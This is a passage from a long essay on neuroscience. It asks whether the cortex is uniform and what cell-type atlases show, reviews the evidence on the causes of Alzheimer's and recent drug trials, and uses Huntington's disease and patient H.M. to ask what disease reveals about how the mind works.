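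The column itself has fared badly. For its fiftieth anniversary, the visual neuroscientists Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column*, reviewed the evidence and came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe three problems that have persisted through seventy years of research:

- **Columns have no visible edges.** Stained slices of cortex show vertical bands of cells but no boundaries between one column and the next. Mountcastle later proposed a smaller unit, the minicolumn, with stronger connections running vertically than sideways. But in the cat's visual cortex, 90% of the synapses link to neurons more than 100 micrometres away from the minicolumn, which is itself only about 30 micrometres in radius.
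- **Many areas do not respond in columns.** In the auditory cortex, for example, a map of sound features often covers only some of the layers.
- **Columns vary between and within species.** Rats and squirrels have neurons tuned to lines at particular angles, but the neurons do not form columns. Ocular dominance columns, stripes of cortex that respond mainly to one eye, were missing in 30% of the squirrel monkeys that researchers examined. Others had them in only part of the visual cortex, and could still see normally.

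The squirrel monkeys are probably the best evidence against the column as a working unit, since it is hard to see what columns do for vision if animals see just as well without them. *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* quotes the neuroscientist Dale Purves and colleagues, who suggested that columns are "an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation". Neurons that are active together tend to connect, and stripes may form as a result whether or not they are useful.

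The cortex could have a repeated design even if it isn't built from columns. Some neuroscientists want to replace the column with the "canonical microcircuit", a pattern of connections between kinds of neuron. Signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, reach layer 4 of the cortex. Layer 4 drives layers 2 and 3, which exchange signals with layer 5. Layer 5 drives layer 6 and sends output to regions below the cortex. This pattern has no edges, so the missing column boundaries are not an objection to it. Haueis and Margulies say it is an open question whether all mammals share it. If they do, researchers would have only one wiring plan to learn, but they could not cut out a piece of cortex and expect it to work as it does in place, because the pattern does not come in separable copies.

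### One computation or many

Marcus and colleagues doubt that there is one wiring plan. They suggest that the cortex contains a varied set of reusable computations, and list ten in a table they call preliminary. These include recognising patterns, holding something in working memory, putting events in order, and gain control, which adjusts how sensitive neurons are to their input. They expect some of the computations to occur all over the cortex and others only in certain areas.

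Their evidence is that cortical areas differ more than they appear to. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, have up to 23 times as many dendritic spines as neurons in the primary visual cortex. Spines are tiny bumps on the dendrites, where most excitatory synapses sit. Neurons in the frontal cortex are also much more likely to connect back to one another. In the motor cortex, the main local connections run from layer 2 down to layer 5, while sensory areas also have prominent connections running up from layer 4. The mix of inhibitory cells also differs between areas.

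Marcus and colleagues also suggest why the cortex looks so uniform. Development might lay out the same layers and cell shapes everywhere, then use molecular tags to finish the wiring differently in each area. Someone looking at cell shapes would see one repeated circuit, even if the detailed connections made the areas do different things.

The differences are real, but a supporter of uniformity can treat them as settings of one algorithm. An area that needs to combine more inputs could run the same algorithm with more spines. To decide between the two views, someone would have to state the algorithm precisely enough to check whether each area runs it. Even if Marcus and colleagues are right, ten computations would not be too many to study, though learning how they combine may be harder.

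### What the rewired ferrets could do

The best-known evidence for uniformity comes from experiments on ferrets by Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex therefore received visual input as it developed. Many of its neurons came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, and they formed a similar but less orderly map.

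In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether the animals could use this input. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they saw a light and another when they heard a sound. During training, they showed the light only where the normal side of the brain would process it. Then they cut off the usual visual route on the rewired side and showed the light to that side. The ferrets went to the spout for light, responding to the signal as something seen even though it had reached their auditory cortex. Their vision through the rewired pathway was less sharp than normal.

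This is impressive evidence that input helps determine what a piece of cortex does, but Marcus and colleagues give several reasons not to generalise from it. The rewired auditory cortex kept some of its original properties, and its anatomy changed only partly. Molecular cues shared by the visual and auditory areas also helped guide the fibres. Most importantly, both areas are primary sensory areas, which might share a way of recognising patterns that the rest of the cortex lacks. As of 2014, Marcus and colleagues knew of no published report of successful routing of visual input to a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex.

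### Where the cell types are

If the brain repeats a few designs, it should not need a great many kinds of neuron. Biologists can now test this by measuring which genes are active in individual cells. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, did so across the whole mouse brain. They collected data from about 7 million cells, kept the best 4 million, and sorted them by similarity into 5,322 types, of which 5,205 are types of neuron. They then used slices from another mouse brain to find where each type occurs. The neurons fall into these groups:

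| Group of neurons in the mouse brain | Types |
|---|---:|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and related areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby regions | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and epithalamus | 148 |
| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
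| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

Some types belong to two groups, so the rows add up to more than the total. The last two rows do not overlap and together contain nearly half of all neuronal types. The cortex has relatively few types despite its size.

The human brain looks similar. *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)* describes how a team that included Sten Linnarsson of the Karolinska Institute sampled more than 100 places in three adult brains and analysed over 3.3 million cells. The team sorted the cells into 31 broad groups, which it divided into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. It found high diversity among neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain.

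These numbers depend on where researchers draw the line between two types. Yao and colleagues could assign cells to their 5,322 finest types with a median accuracy of 87%, and to 338 broader types with a median accuracy of 98%. So the exact total doesn't mean much, though it is far below one type per neuron. The distribution across regions is more informative, and it surprised many people. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, recall that the neuroscientist Richard Masland extrapolated from the retina to estimate that the cortex alone might contain as many as 1,000 types.

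The atlases support a modest form of cortical uniformity, in which different areas of cortex use much the same kinds of cell. They don't show that the areas compute the same thing, because two areas could contain identical cell types with different connections, as Marcus and colleagues proposed.

### A uniform learner with innate controls

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has a theory of the brain that allows for both uniformity and variety. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he hypothesises that more than 90% of the brain by volume exists solely to run algorithms that learn from scratch. Such algorithms produce nothing useful until they have learned from experience, like a memory that starts out empty. Byrnes calls this part the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus,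 is the Steering Subsystem. It has innate circuits that control reflexes and drives, and it supplies the rewards and punishments that guide learning.

Chen and Macosko use this division to explain the atlases. They propose that the number of cell types, T, grows with the number of neurons, N, according to

T = aNᵏ

where a is a constant and the exponent k differs between the two subsystems. In the learning regions k is below 1, because a bigger cortex is mostly more copies of the same units. Engineers enlarge artificial neural networks in much the same way. In the steering regions k is above 1, because each new innate behaviour needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for instance, requires the brainstem to activate dozens of muscles in order while it monitors breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. An animal cannot safely learn this by trial and error.

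They compare the steering regions to the reward function of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it developed all its strategies from that signal. An animal needs a much longer list of things to seek and avoid. Experimenters can produce thirst, itch or nausea in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering regions.

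Chen and Macosko's preprint has not been peer reviewed. Chen and Macosko also credit Byrnes with inspiring the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing, so their agreement with him is not independent support. The atlas data are independent, but they fit the theory imperfectly. Chen and Macosko describe the steering regions as full of highly distinct, specialised cells, whereas Yao and colleagues found that the many types in the lower part of the mouse brain are more closely related to one another than the fewer types in the upper part are. The diversity of cells in the brainstem also does not show that the cortex learns from scratch, because, as Marcus and colleagues point out, genes could set up different circuits in different cortical areas before any experience.

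Still, Byrnes's division is useful because an engineer would have to approach the two halves differently. For the learning half, someone has to discover a small number of algorithms and the settings that suit them to different tasks. After that, most of the work is copying them. The discovery could take one insight or many decades, and counting cell types gives little idea which. The steering half would need more case-by-case work. Chen and Macosko doubt that researchers can rely on shared principles there, and think they will have to characterise thousands of cell types exhaustively.

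How much of the dictionary anyone needs depends on the goal. A machine with a mind's abilities doesn't need a swallowing circuit, and its designers can choose its rewards, as AlphaZero's did. Somebody trying to explain addiction, or to copy a particular person, would need much more of the steering half. If Byrnes is right, much of the brain's variety is in a part that some engineers could mostly skip. It is less clear whether they could skip drives such as curiosity and social bonding, which Chen and Macosko also assign to the steering regions. A machine might need something like these drives to learn what a child learns, but nobody knows which ones.

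### How the parts exchange information

Suppose neuroscientists understood every repeated circuit in the cortex. They would still have to explain how one circuit uses what another has worked out. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" involve the same animal, the same person and the same action, so a brain must also represent who did what. Linking a role such as "subject" to whatever fills it is called variable binding. Marcus and colleagues describe four proposals for how neurons might do it:

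- **Pointers.** Activity in one patch of prefrontal cortex stands for the location of another patch. It instructs the basal ganglia, a group of structures below the cortex, to let information into or out of that patch, whatever the information is. A computer uses memory addresses in a similar way.
- **A shared network.** Each concept is a stable pattern of activity in one network that spans many regions. The brain switches parts of the network on and off to move a pattern from the place for subjects to the place for objects.
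- **Vectors.** A group of neurons represents each word and each role as a long list of numbers. The brain combines a role with its filler by a kind of multiplication, written ⊗, and adds the results.
- **Synchrony.** The neurons for "subject" and "dog" oscillate in step, while those for "object" and "man" oscillate together at a different phase.

In the vector proposal, the first sentence becomes, leaving out the verb,

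S = subject ⊗ dog + object ⊗ man

Swapping the dog and the man would give a different S. To recover the subject, another group of neurons applies an approximate inverse of "subject" to S and gets a noisy version of "dog". The proposal's main attraction is that the same connections work for any pair of words, but Marcus and colleagues said it was unclear whether the brain has the precise connections this requires. They also listed four proposals for the simpler problem of routing signals from one area to another. A reverse engineer who knew what every area computed, but not which of these schemes the brain uses, would be missing a large part of the design.

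Neuroscientists do not fully agree about the brain's large-scale arrangement either. Haueis and Margulies point out that the field now uses "hierarchy" in two senses. In the older sense, an area ranks higher if it represents more complex information, and in the newer sense, if it has more influence on the whole network. The visual area V4, which represents colours and complex shapes, is in the middle of the visual hierarchy by the older measure but near the top of the entire brain by the newer one. In macaque data, V4 connects directly to a larger share of other areas than any other area does, and more of the shortest routes between areas pass through it.

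An area with that many connections is hard to study alone, but one such hub need not make the whole system inseparable. Simon found the same difficulty in economics, where consumer spending has strong links to most industries, and treated it as a special case in an otherwise nearly decomposable system. Haueis and Margulies also cite studies in which researchers divided the brain into modules using only its pattern of connections, and the modules matched well-known functional divisions. Separability looks much more plausible for whole systems, such as vision or movement, than for columns.

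Some signals do not follow the brain's wiring. Neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that often act on cells some distance away. About 79% of the cell types that Yao and colleagues found in the mouse have at least one neuropeptide gene switched on. Chen and Macosko note that dozens of these signalling systems, often starting in the steering regions, reach receptors throughout the brain. If the signals mostly carry slow, general information, such as how hungry the animal is, they are the kind of aggregate influence that Simon's theory allows between separable parts. If they carry many specific messages between particular cell types, researchers will have to study those parts together.

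## What is known about the causes of Alzheimer's, and what that says about the mind

Premise 1, that scientists cannot explain Alzheimer's, is true of the common form, which usually begins after 65. It is less true of the rare inherited forms, because geneticists know what starts them. But even in those cases, nobody can trace every step from the first chemical change to memory loss.

### From protein fragments to lost memories

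The German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer described the disease in 1906 after examining the brain of Auguste Deter, who had become confused and forgetful by the age of 51. Under the microscope he saw two kinds of deposit, now known as plaques and tangles. Researchers have since worked out a typical order of events:

1. Neurons make a protein called APP, and enzymes cut it into pieces. One piece is amyloid-beta, usually 40 or 42 amino acids long. The longer version sticks together more easily. Clumps of it grow into plaques between the cells, often 15 years or more before anybody notices a symptom.
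2. Inside neurons, a protein called tau normally steadies the tiny tubes along which cells move supplies. In Alzheimer's, tau picks up extra phosphate, comes off the tubes and forms tangles. In the cortex, tangles usually appear first in the entorhinal cortex, on the inner side of the temporal lobe, and later spread much more widely.
3. Synapses disappear and neurons die.
4. Memory fails. The entorhinal cortex carries most of the signals between the rest of the cortex and the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events. This is why patients typically forget this morning's conversation while still remembering their school days. Language, judgement and the ability to cook or dress fail later.

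This order does not prove that each event causes the next. The amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, is that the build-up of amyloid-beta starts the chain. But plaques correlate poorly with symptoms, and roughly a quarter of people in their seventies with normal memories have them. Tangles correlate better. In 1991, Robert Terry and his colleagues compared patients' brains with their earlier test scores and found that the loss of synapses correlated best. The hypothesis could still be true if amyloid sets off a process that later continues without it, but then removing amyloid from somebody who is already ill might not help much.

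### The genetic evidence for amyloid

In 1991 geneticists found a mutation in the APP gene in families whose members developed Alzheimer's in middle age. In 1995 they found mutations with the same effect in two more genes, PSEN1 and PSEN2, which encode the working part of the enzyme that makes the final cut to release amyloid-beta from the APP protein. All three genes are therefore involved in producing amyloid-beta, and most of the mutations raise either its total amount or the share of its longer, stickier version.

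People with Down syndrome provide separate evidence. They have three copies of chromosome 21, which carries the APP gene, and nearly all of them have plaques and tangles by about age 40. Other cases suggest that the extra copy of APP, rather than of another gene on the chromosome, is responsible. Doctors have described a few people with Down syndrome whose extra piece of chromosome did not include APP, and who reached their seventies without Alzheimer's. Families with an extra copy of APP but no Down syndrome develop the disease early.

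Another variant of APP has the opposite effect. In 2012 researchers in Iceland reported that it reduced amyloid-beta production in cells by about 40%, and that it was about five times as common among very old people without Alzheimer's as among patients. The risk of Alzheimer's therefore rises and falls with amyloid production. This is strong evidence that amyloid is a cause, because people have their genes from conception, so the disease cannot have produced the variants.

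Findings from these families may not generalise to other patients. The inherited forms make up less than 1% of cases, and most patients with the common form do not seem to overproduce amyloid-beta. Some biologists also argue that PSEN1 mutations cause harm by stopping the enzyme's other functions, and that the plaques are a side effect. That account explains Down syndrome and the Icelandic variant less well, because they do not involve the PSEN genes.

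The case of a Colombian woman, Aliria Piedrahita de Villegas, showed that a lot of amyloid is not always enough to cause memory problems. She had a PSEN1 mutation that usually causes them at about 44, but hers did not begin until her seventies. Scans found a very large amount of amyloid in her brain but surprisingly little tau. She also had two copies of a rare variant of another gene, APOE, which may have protected her. If so, something can interrupt the disease after amyloid builds up and before tau does, but biologists do not yet know exactly what.

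In June 2024 Nature retracted a famous 2006 paper that supported the amyloid hypothesis. In it, Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and their colleagues reported that one particular cluster of amyloid-beta, Aβ*56, caused memory loss when they injected it into young rats. In 2022 the journalist Charles Piller reported in Science that the neurologist Matthew Schrag had found signs of doctored images in the paper. Ashe agreed to the retraction but said she still believed the conclusions. The retraction discredits one candidate for the harmful form of amyloid, but the evidence from families, Down syndrome and Iceland doesn't depend on that paper.

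### Other possible causes

The strongest common genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's is APOE4, a variant of the gene for a protein that carries fats. In people of European descent, one copy roughly triples the risk and two copies raise it about tenfold. APOE4 slows the removal of amyloid-beta, which fits the amyloid hypothesis, but it also affects inflammation and the supply of fats to neurons. Many carriers never develop dementia, and Alzheimer's also occurs in many people without the variant.

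In 1998 geneticists found that mutations in the tau gene cause another kind of dementia, in which patients have tau tangles but no amyloid plaques. Faulty tau is therefore enough to kill neurons without amyloid. The finding also suggests that tangles do not cause plaques, so if one leads to the other in Alzheimer's, amyloid probably comes first.

Inflammation also contributes to some extent. A rare variant of TREM2, a gene active in the brain's immune cells, raises the risk by about as much as one copy of APOE4. Those cells can clear amyloid, but they may also destroy healthy synapses. Most older patients have damaged blood vessels in the brain as well as plaques. The vascular damage worsens their symptoms, though it is less clear that it can start the disease.

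A minority of researchers suspect that infection is a cause. Wales created an unusually good test of this idea by offering a shingles vaccine only to people born on or after 2 September 1933, since people born just before and just after that date should otherwise be much alike. In 2025 Markus Eyting, Pascal Geldsetzer and their colleagues estimated from health records that vaccination reduced new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth over seven years. They counted dementia of every kind, and the vaccine might work by changing the immune system rather than by stopping a virus. In a later trial of 120 people with early Alzheimer's and signs of past herpes infection, an antiviral drug did not slow decline compared with a placebo.

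The most recently proposed cause is a shortage of lithium in the brain. Liviu Aron, Bruce Yankner and their colleagues at Harvard Medical School reported in Nature in August 2025 that, of the 27 metals they measured in brain tissue, only lithium was clearly lower in people with mild memory problems. Amyloid plaques seemed to trap it. Mice on a low-lithium diet developed more amyloid and tau, lost synapses and did worse on memory tests. A lithium compound that binds less to amyloid reversed much of the damage. These findings are compatible with the amyloid hypothesis, since plaques that trap lithium could cause a shortage that produces more plaques. But many treatments that restored memory in mice have failed in people.

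### What the drug trials found

Drug trials can test these ideas in people with the ordinary form of the disease. Most trials use a scale called the CDR-SB. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then scores six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 to 3. The total runs from 0 to 18, and a higher score means more severe impairment.

| Drug and trial | Target | People compared | Length | Difference from placebo, in points | Rate of decline |
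|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab, Clarity AD | Amyloid | 1,795 | 18 months | 0.45 better | 27% slower |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | Amyloid | 1,736 | 76 weeks | 0.70 better | 29% slower |
| Semaglutide, EVOKE | Metabolism, inflammation | 1,855 | 104 weeks | 0.08 better* | No clear change |
| Semaglutide, EVOKE+ | Metabolism, inflammation | 1,953 | 104 weeks | 0.10 worse* | No clear change |
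| AR1001, POLARIS-AD | The enzyme PDE5 | 1,535 | 52 weeks | 0.11 better* | 7% slower* |
| Diranersen at its lowest dose, CELIA | Tau | 175 | 96 weeks | 1.09 better* | 38% slower* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Lecanemab is an antibody that binds to clumps of amyloid-beta. In *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people with early symptoms and confirmed amyloid to an infusion of the drug or a placebo every two weeks. Over 18 months, the treated group worsened by 1.21 points and the placebo group by 1.66. If the placebo group declined steadily, it had worsened by 1.21 points after about 13 months, so the drug delayed the decline by roughly five months. Scans showed brain swelling or fluid in 12.6% of the people treated.

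The donanemab trial shows why a drug's benefit should be reported in points as well as percentages. Its main measure was a 144-point scale of thinking and daily life. According to *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease*, the drug slowed decline on that scale by 35.1% in people with low or medium levels of tau and by 22.3% in all participants. The gains in points were nearly the same, at 3.25 and 2.92. Much of the gap between the percentages arises because people with more tau decline faster, so a similar gain is a smaller share of what they lose.

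Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice such gains. *Clinical meaningfulness of anti‐amyloid therapies in early Alzheimer's disease* explains that half a point on the CDR-SB can separate slight forgetfulness from memory loss that interferes with daily life. But an average of 0.45 doesn't mean that each patient gains that half point. In *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer’s disease*, Santos and da Silva (2026) give the smallest change that matters to patients as about 1 point for those with mild impairment and 2 points for those with mild dementia. Both antibodies fall short of these thresholds. Santos and da Silva also warn that side effects can reveal who is taking the drug, which may bias the ratings in either direction.

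In April 2026 the dispute widened to the amyloid hypothesis. In *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, reviewers for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined 17 trials of seven anti-amyloid antibodies, with 20,342 participants in total. They called the drugs' effect on thinking trivial, said that removing amyloid did not seem to bring meaningful benefits, and advised researchers to pursue other mechanisms.

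Santos and da Silva reply that four of the seven antibodies removed no plaque or removed it incompletely, so the average doesn't show what happens when a drug does clear it. *Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease* (Tijms, van Harten and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes pooling such different drugs. The Cochrane reviewers answered in *Letter to the editor* that some earlier antibodies, including gantenerumab, had removed amyloid too. That is true, but gantenerumab took 116 weeks to lower amyloid about as much as lecanemab had in 18 months, and only about a quarter of its patients fell below the threshold for a positive scan. Santos and da Silva have the stronger argument. The pooled result is a fair measure of whether these drugs have worked on average, but it is a poor test of the amyloid hypothesis.

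A better test is to compare how much amyloid each drug removed with how much it slowed decline. Researchers measure amyloid in centiloids, on which a young healthy brain scores about 0 and a typical Alzheimer's patient about 100. Santos and da Silva cite an analysis that estimated

benefit on the CDR-SB ≈ 0.06 × (centiloids removed ÷ 10)

over the length of a trial. Lecanemab removed 59 centiloids more than placebo, which gives 0.35 points, and donanemab removed 88, which gives 0.53. Both are a little below the observed benefits. By the same formula, removing all 100 centiloids from a typical patient would save 0.6 points, while the placebo group in Clarity AD lost 1.66. If this is about right, most of the decline at that stage no longer depends on how much plaque is left. The estimate assumes that the drugs affect thinking only by removing amyloid, and it applies only to people who already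 have symptoms. Two large trials in people with amyloid but no symptoms, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 and AHEAD 3–45, had not reported by September 2026. They will be a much fairer test of whether amyloid starts the disease.

The semaglutide trials tested a different idea, using a diabetes and obesity drug that reduces inflammation. *Considering evoke and evoke+ outcomes for future Alzheimer’s disease drug development* (Mecca, 2026) notes that people who took drugs of this kind had developed dementia less often. Animal studies were also encouraging. *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)* (2026) reports on two trials in which 3,808 people with early Alzheimer's in 40 countries took semaglutide tablets or a placebo. The trials found no benefit, and their margins of error allow for a gain of at most 0.35 points in one and 0.17 in the other.

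The drug's failure does not rule out inflammation as a cause. *GLP-1 and GIP class drugs have neuroprotective properties* attributes the failure to the drug's poor access to the brain, since its concentration in the fluid around the brain was less than 0.1% of that in the blood. *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease* concludes more generally that patient records and a plausible mechanism can agree and still predict a treatment's effects poorly. That seems right, and it also applies to the shingles and lithium findings.

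Results from November 2026 for diranersen, a drug that reduces the production of tau, are harder to interpret. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports a difference of 1.09 points at the lowest dose, which is bigger than either antibody achieved. But only 60 people received that dose, and the result was not statistically significant, according to BioSpace's *CTAD 2026* (2026). The trial had also missed its main goal of showing that larger doses work better. The Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation, a charity that funds such research, acknowledged in *Diranersen Results at AAIC Provide First Evidence That Targeting Tau May Slow* (2026) that higher doses removed more tau while the lowest dose had the strongest clinical effect. If tau drives the decline, the higher doses should have done better, unless they also did some harm. With 60 patients, luck could explain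 the whole pattern. Diranersen could still succeed in a larger trial, as lecanemab did after missing the main goal of its own mid-sized trial.

AR1001, which acts on the same enzyme as Viagra, had no clear effect in the full trial. BioSpace reports that it did better among the 604 participants who were taking no other Alzheimer's medicine, with a gain of 0.44 points. For the overall gain to be 0.11, the drug must have done about 0.1 points worse than placebo among the other 931. There is no obvious reason why standard medicines would reverse the drug's effect, so the result among the 604 needs to be replicated.

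Researchers have established several parts of the cause. Mutations in APP, PSEN1 and PSEN2 can produce the disease, as can an extra copy of APP. APOE4 raises the risk. Faulty tau can kill neurons without amyloid. Clearing plaques from people with early symptoms probably slows their decline slightly. Researchers still dispute whether amyloid starts the common form, which form of amyloid does the harm, and whether inflammation, damaged blood vessels, infection or a lack of lithium can start the disease or only make it worse. Nobody has explained how a build-up of amyloid makes tau spread beyond the entorhinal cortex, which is probably the biggest gap in the amyloid hypothesis.

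### Does an unexplained disease mean unexplained thought?

Premise 1 is therefore mostly true, at least for the common form of Alzheimer's. The objection depends on premise 1 supporting premise 2, that scientists do not understand how the brain produces thought. Almost no neuroscientist would deny premise 2, and there is direct evidence for it, such as the fact that neuroscientists do not agree on what the cortex computes. It is uncertain whether Alzheimer's adds anything to that evidence.

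Probability theory gives a way to answer. Learning that Alzheimer's is unexplained should change the odds that thought is not understood like this:

new odds = old odds × P(unexplained | thought not understood) ÷ P(unexplained | thought understood)

If Alzheimer's would probably be unexplained even if somebody understood thought, our failure to explain it is only weak evidence that nobody does. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Alzheimer's had a 95% chance of being unexplained today if nobody understood thought, and a 70% chance if somebody did. The ratio of these chances is about 1.36, so a person who started at even odds would end up only 58% confident that nobody understands thought.

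Much of what goes wrong in Alzheimer's looks like a failure of maintenance. Cells do not clear away a protein fragment, the tubes inside them break down, immune cells react badly, and small blood vessels leak. Cells in organs that don't think also have to clear waste and move supplies, so we may learn little about how the mind works from studying these failures.

Scientists can understand what an organ does, and even reproduce that function, without fully knowing why the organ fails. Doctors have known for about a century that the pancreas makes insulin, which lowers blood sugar. As with Alzheimer's, though, they still cannot fully explain the cause of type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. Engineers have nevertheless built systems that measure blood sugar and automatically pump in the right amount of insulin. Controlling blood sugar is far simpler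 than thinking, so this example does not show how hard the brain would be to reverse-engineer.

The objection is stronger at the last step of the chain, from lost synapses to lost memories. Given a complete list of the synapses a patient had lost in the past year, a neuroscientist with a good theory of memory should be able to work out roughly what the patient had forgotten. Nobody can do this. Neuroscientists can predict that damage around the hippocampus will affect recent memories first, but this link between anatomy and thought, though real, is too coarse for them to predict whether the patient will still recognise a neighbour.

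Pathologists regularly find enough plaques and tangles for a diagnosis of Alzheimer's in the brains of people who had no dementia when they died, and researchers cannot fully explain why. People with more education tend to develop symptoms later, and many researchers credit a "cognitive reserve" that lets the brain work around damage. To explain that reserve, they would have to know how the brain spreads a task across its cells and reassigns it when some of them die. I don't think cell biology alone could answer that, because it is a question about how the brain computes.

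Some evidence from Alzheimer's is relevant to premise 2, but it is not the evidence people usually give. Horgan cited failed treatments, most of which targeted amyloid or other early causes. Their failure is better evidence about proteins and drug design than about thought.

The slow progress on Alzheimer's is also weak evidence for premise 4, that the understanding will not come within decades. Alzheimer's research is slow partly because the disease progresses slowly. The semaglutide researchers took almost five years to test one idea, from the start of recruitment in May 2021 to publication in March 2026. They had to screen 9,981 people and then wait for the participants to decline. Someone studying how a mouse recognises an object can run an experiment in a few weeks, change it and run it again.

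### Huntington's disease, with a known cause

Huntington's disease shows what might follow if biologists found the cause of Alzheimer's. In 1993 a large team of geneticists identified the gene responsible, which contains the DNA letters CAG repeated many times in a row. People with 35 or fewer repeats do not develop the disease, while those with 40 or more almost certainly will if they live long enough, and more repeats usually mean an earlier start. A healthy 20-year-old can therefore learn from a cheap test that uncontrolled movements, changes of personality and dementia are coming, whereas nothing known about ordinary Alzheimer's allows nearly so exact a prediction.

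More than thirty years later there is still no cure for Huntington's disease. The drug tominersen lowered the amount of the faulty protein, but Roche stopped a trial with 791 participants in 2021, and patients on the more frequent dose had done worse than those on placebo. In September 2025 the company uniQure reported that a gene therapy had slowed the disease by 75% over three years. That would be remarkable if it held up, but the figure came from only 12 patients at the higher dose, and uniQure compared them with records of untreated patients instead of a randomly assigned placebo group.

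Even the steps between the Huntington's gene and the dying cells took decades to work out. In 2025 Robert Handsaker, Steven McCarroll and their colleagues found that the number of repeats in this gene keeps growing inside certain neurons throughout life. A neuron may start with 40 or so repeats and seem healthy for decades, then pass about 150 and die fairly soon afterwards. This was a major discovery about Huntington's, but it doesn't obviously help explain mental abilities such as planning a sentence.

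The step from premise 1 to premise 2 assumes that people who understood thought could explain Alzheimer's. Diabetes counts against that assumption, but Huntington's does not, because it shows only that people can explain much of a disease without understanding thought. Huntington's does suggest that a breakthrough in Alzheimer's would not help the optimists' case. If somebody proved tomorrow that amyloid starts every case, there would be strong reason to doubt premise 1, but neuroscientists would know hardly any more about the mind.

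Doctors learned something about brain function from where Huntington's damages the brain. The disease attacks the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select movements. Many of the neurons that die first would normally suppress unwanted movements, which fits the jerks and twitches of the early stages. Anatomists had worked this out by 1989, four years before anyone found the gene.

### What patient H.M. taught neuroscientists

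People with damage in a known part of the brain have often been the most useful patients for studying thought. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who for years could say little except "tan", though he seemed to understand other people. Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and concluded that this region was necessary for speech, a conclusion that didn't depend on knowing what had caused the damage.

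Researchers learned much more from Henry Molaison, whom they called H.M. to protect his privacy. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville treated his severe epilepsy by removing the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus and most of the entorhinal cortex. His seizures became less frequent, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events. He would meet the same researcher day after day without recognising her.

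The psychologist Brenda Milner found that H.M. still had normal intelligence, could remember much of his childhood, and could hold a number in mind for as long as he kept rehearsing it. In one experiment, she asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which is difficult at first for anyone. He improved over three days of practice and kept the improvement overnight, although each day he did not remember having done it before.

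It was reasonable to conclude from this that memory is more than one ability. The brain can learn a skill or hold something in mind for a few seconds without the parts that H.M. had lost, but it needs them to form new memories of events. His childhood memories suggested that it stores old memories at least partly elsewhere. Milner reached these findings about how the mind works without a theory of epilepsy. Nobody ever established what caused H.M.'s epilepsy, though a bicycle had knocked him down when he was a child and some of his relatives had epilepsy too.

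The case also shows the limits of this kind of evidence. Researchers learned what the region is for and which abilities don't depend on it, but not how its neurons store anything. In Marr's terms, H.M. helped them define the problem that the hippocampus solves and locate the physical parts involved, but the algorithm those parts carry out remained unknown. Even the location was less exact than it seemed. After H.M. died in 2008, researchers examined his brain and found that Scoville had removed less of the hippocampus than he had thought.

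Alzheimer's is a worse guide to the mind than H.M.'s case because its damage spreads through many regions over years and differs between patients, so it is hard to link a lost ability to a particular damaged region. For example, pathologists had known for decades that tangles tend to appear early in the entorhinal cortex, but they could not tell from this what its neurons compute. In 2005 May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and their colleagues recorded from healthy rats and found that some of these neurons fire whenever the rat crosses any of a set of evenly spaced points on the floor that form a triangular grid. These "grid cells" seem to help an animal keep track of where it is.

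## Testing the methods of neuroscience on systems already understood

Neuroscientists cannot look up the right answer about a brain, so a method might give a plausible but wrong account of a circuit and nobody would find out for years. A few researchers have therefore tried neuroscience's methods on systems that people already understand, such as a computer chip. If a method fails on a chip even with perfect data, collecting more data of the same kind from brains may not bring understanding either. That would support premise 4, that the understanding will not come within decades, because neuroscientists can count on getting more data but not better ideas.

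### Lazebnik's radio

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had a similar worry about the study of cells. He worked on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and thought that the roughly 10,000 papers published on it each year were making it harder to understand. A school mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. So in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair his wife's broken transistor radio, knowing only that it was a box meant to play music.

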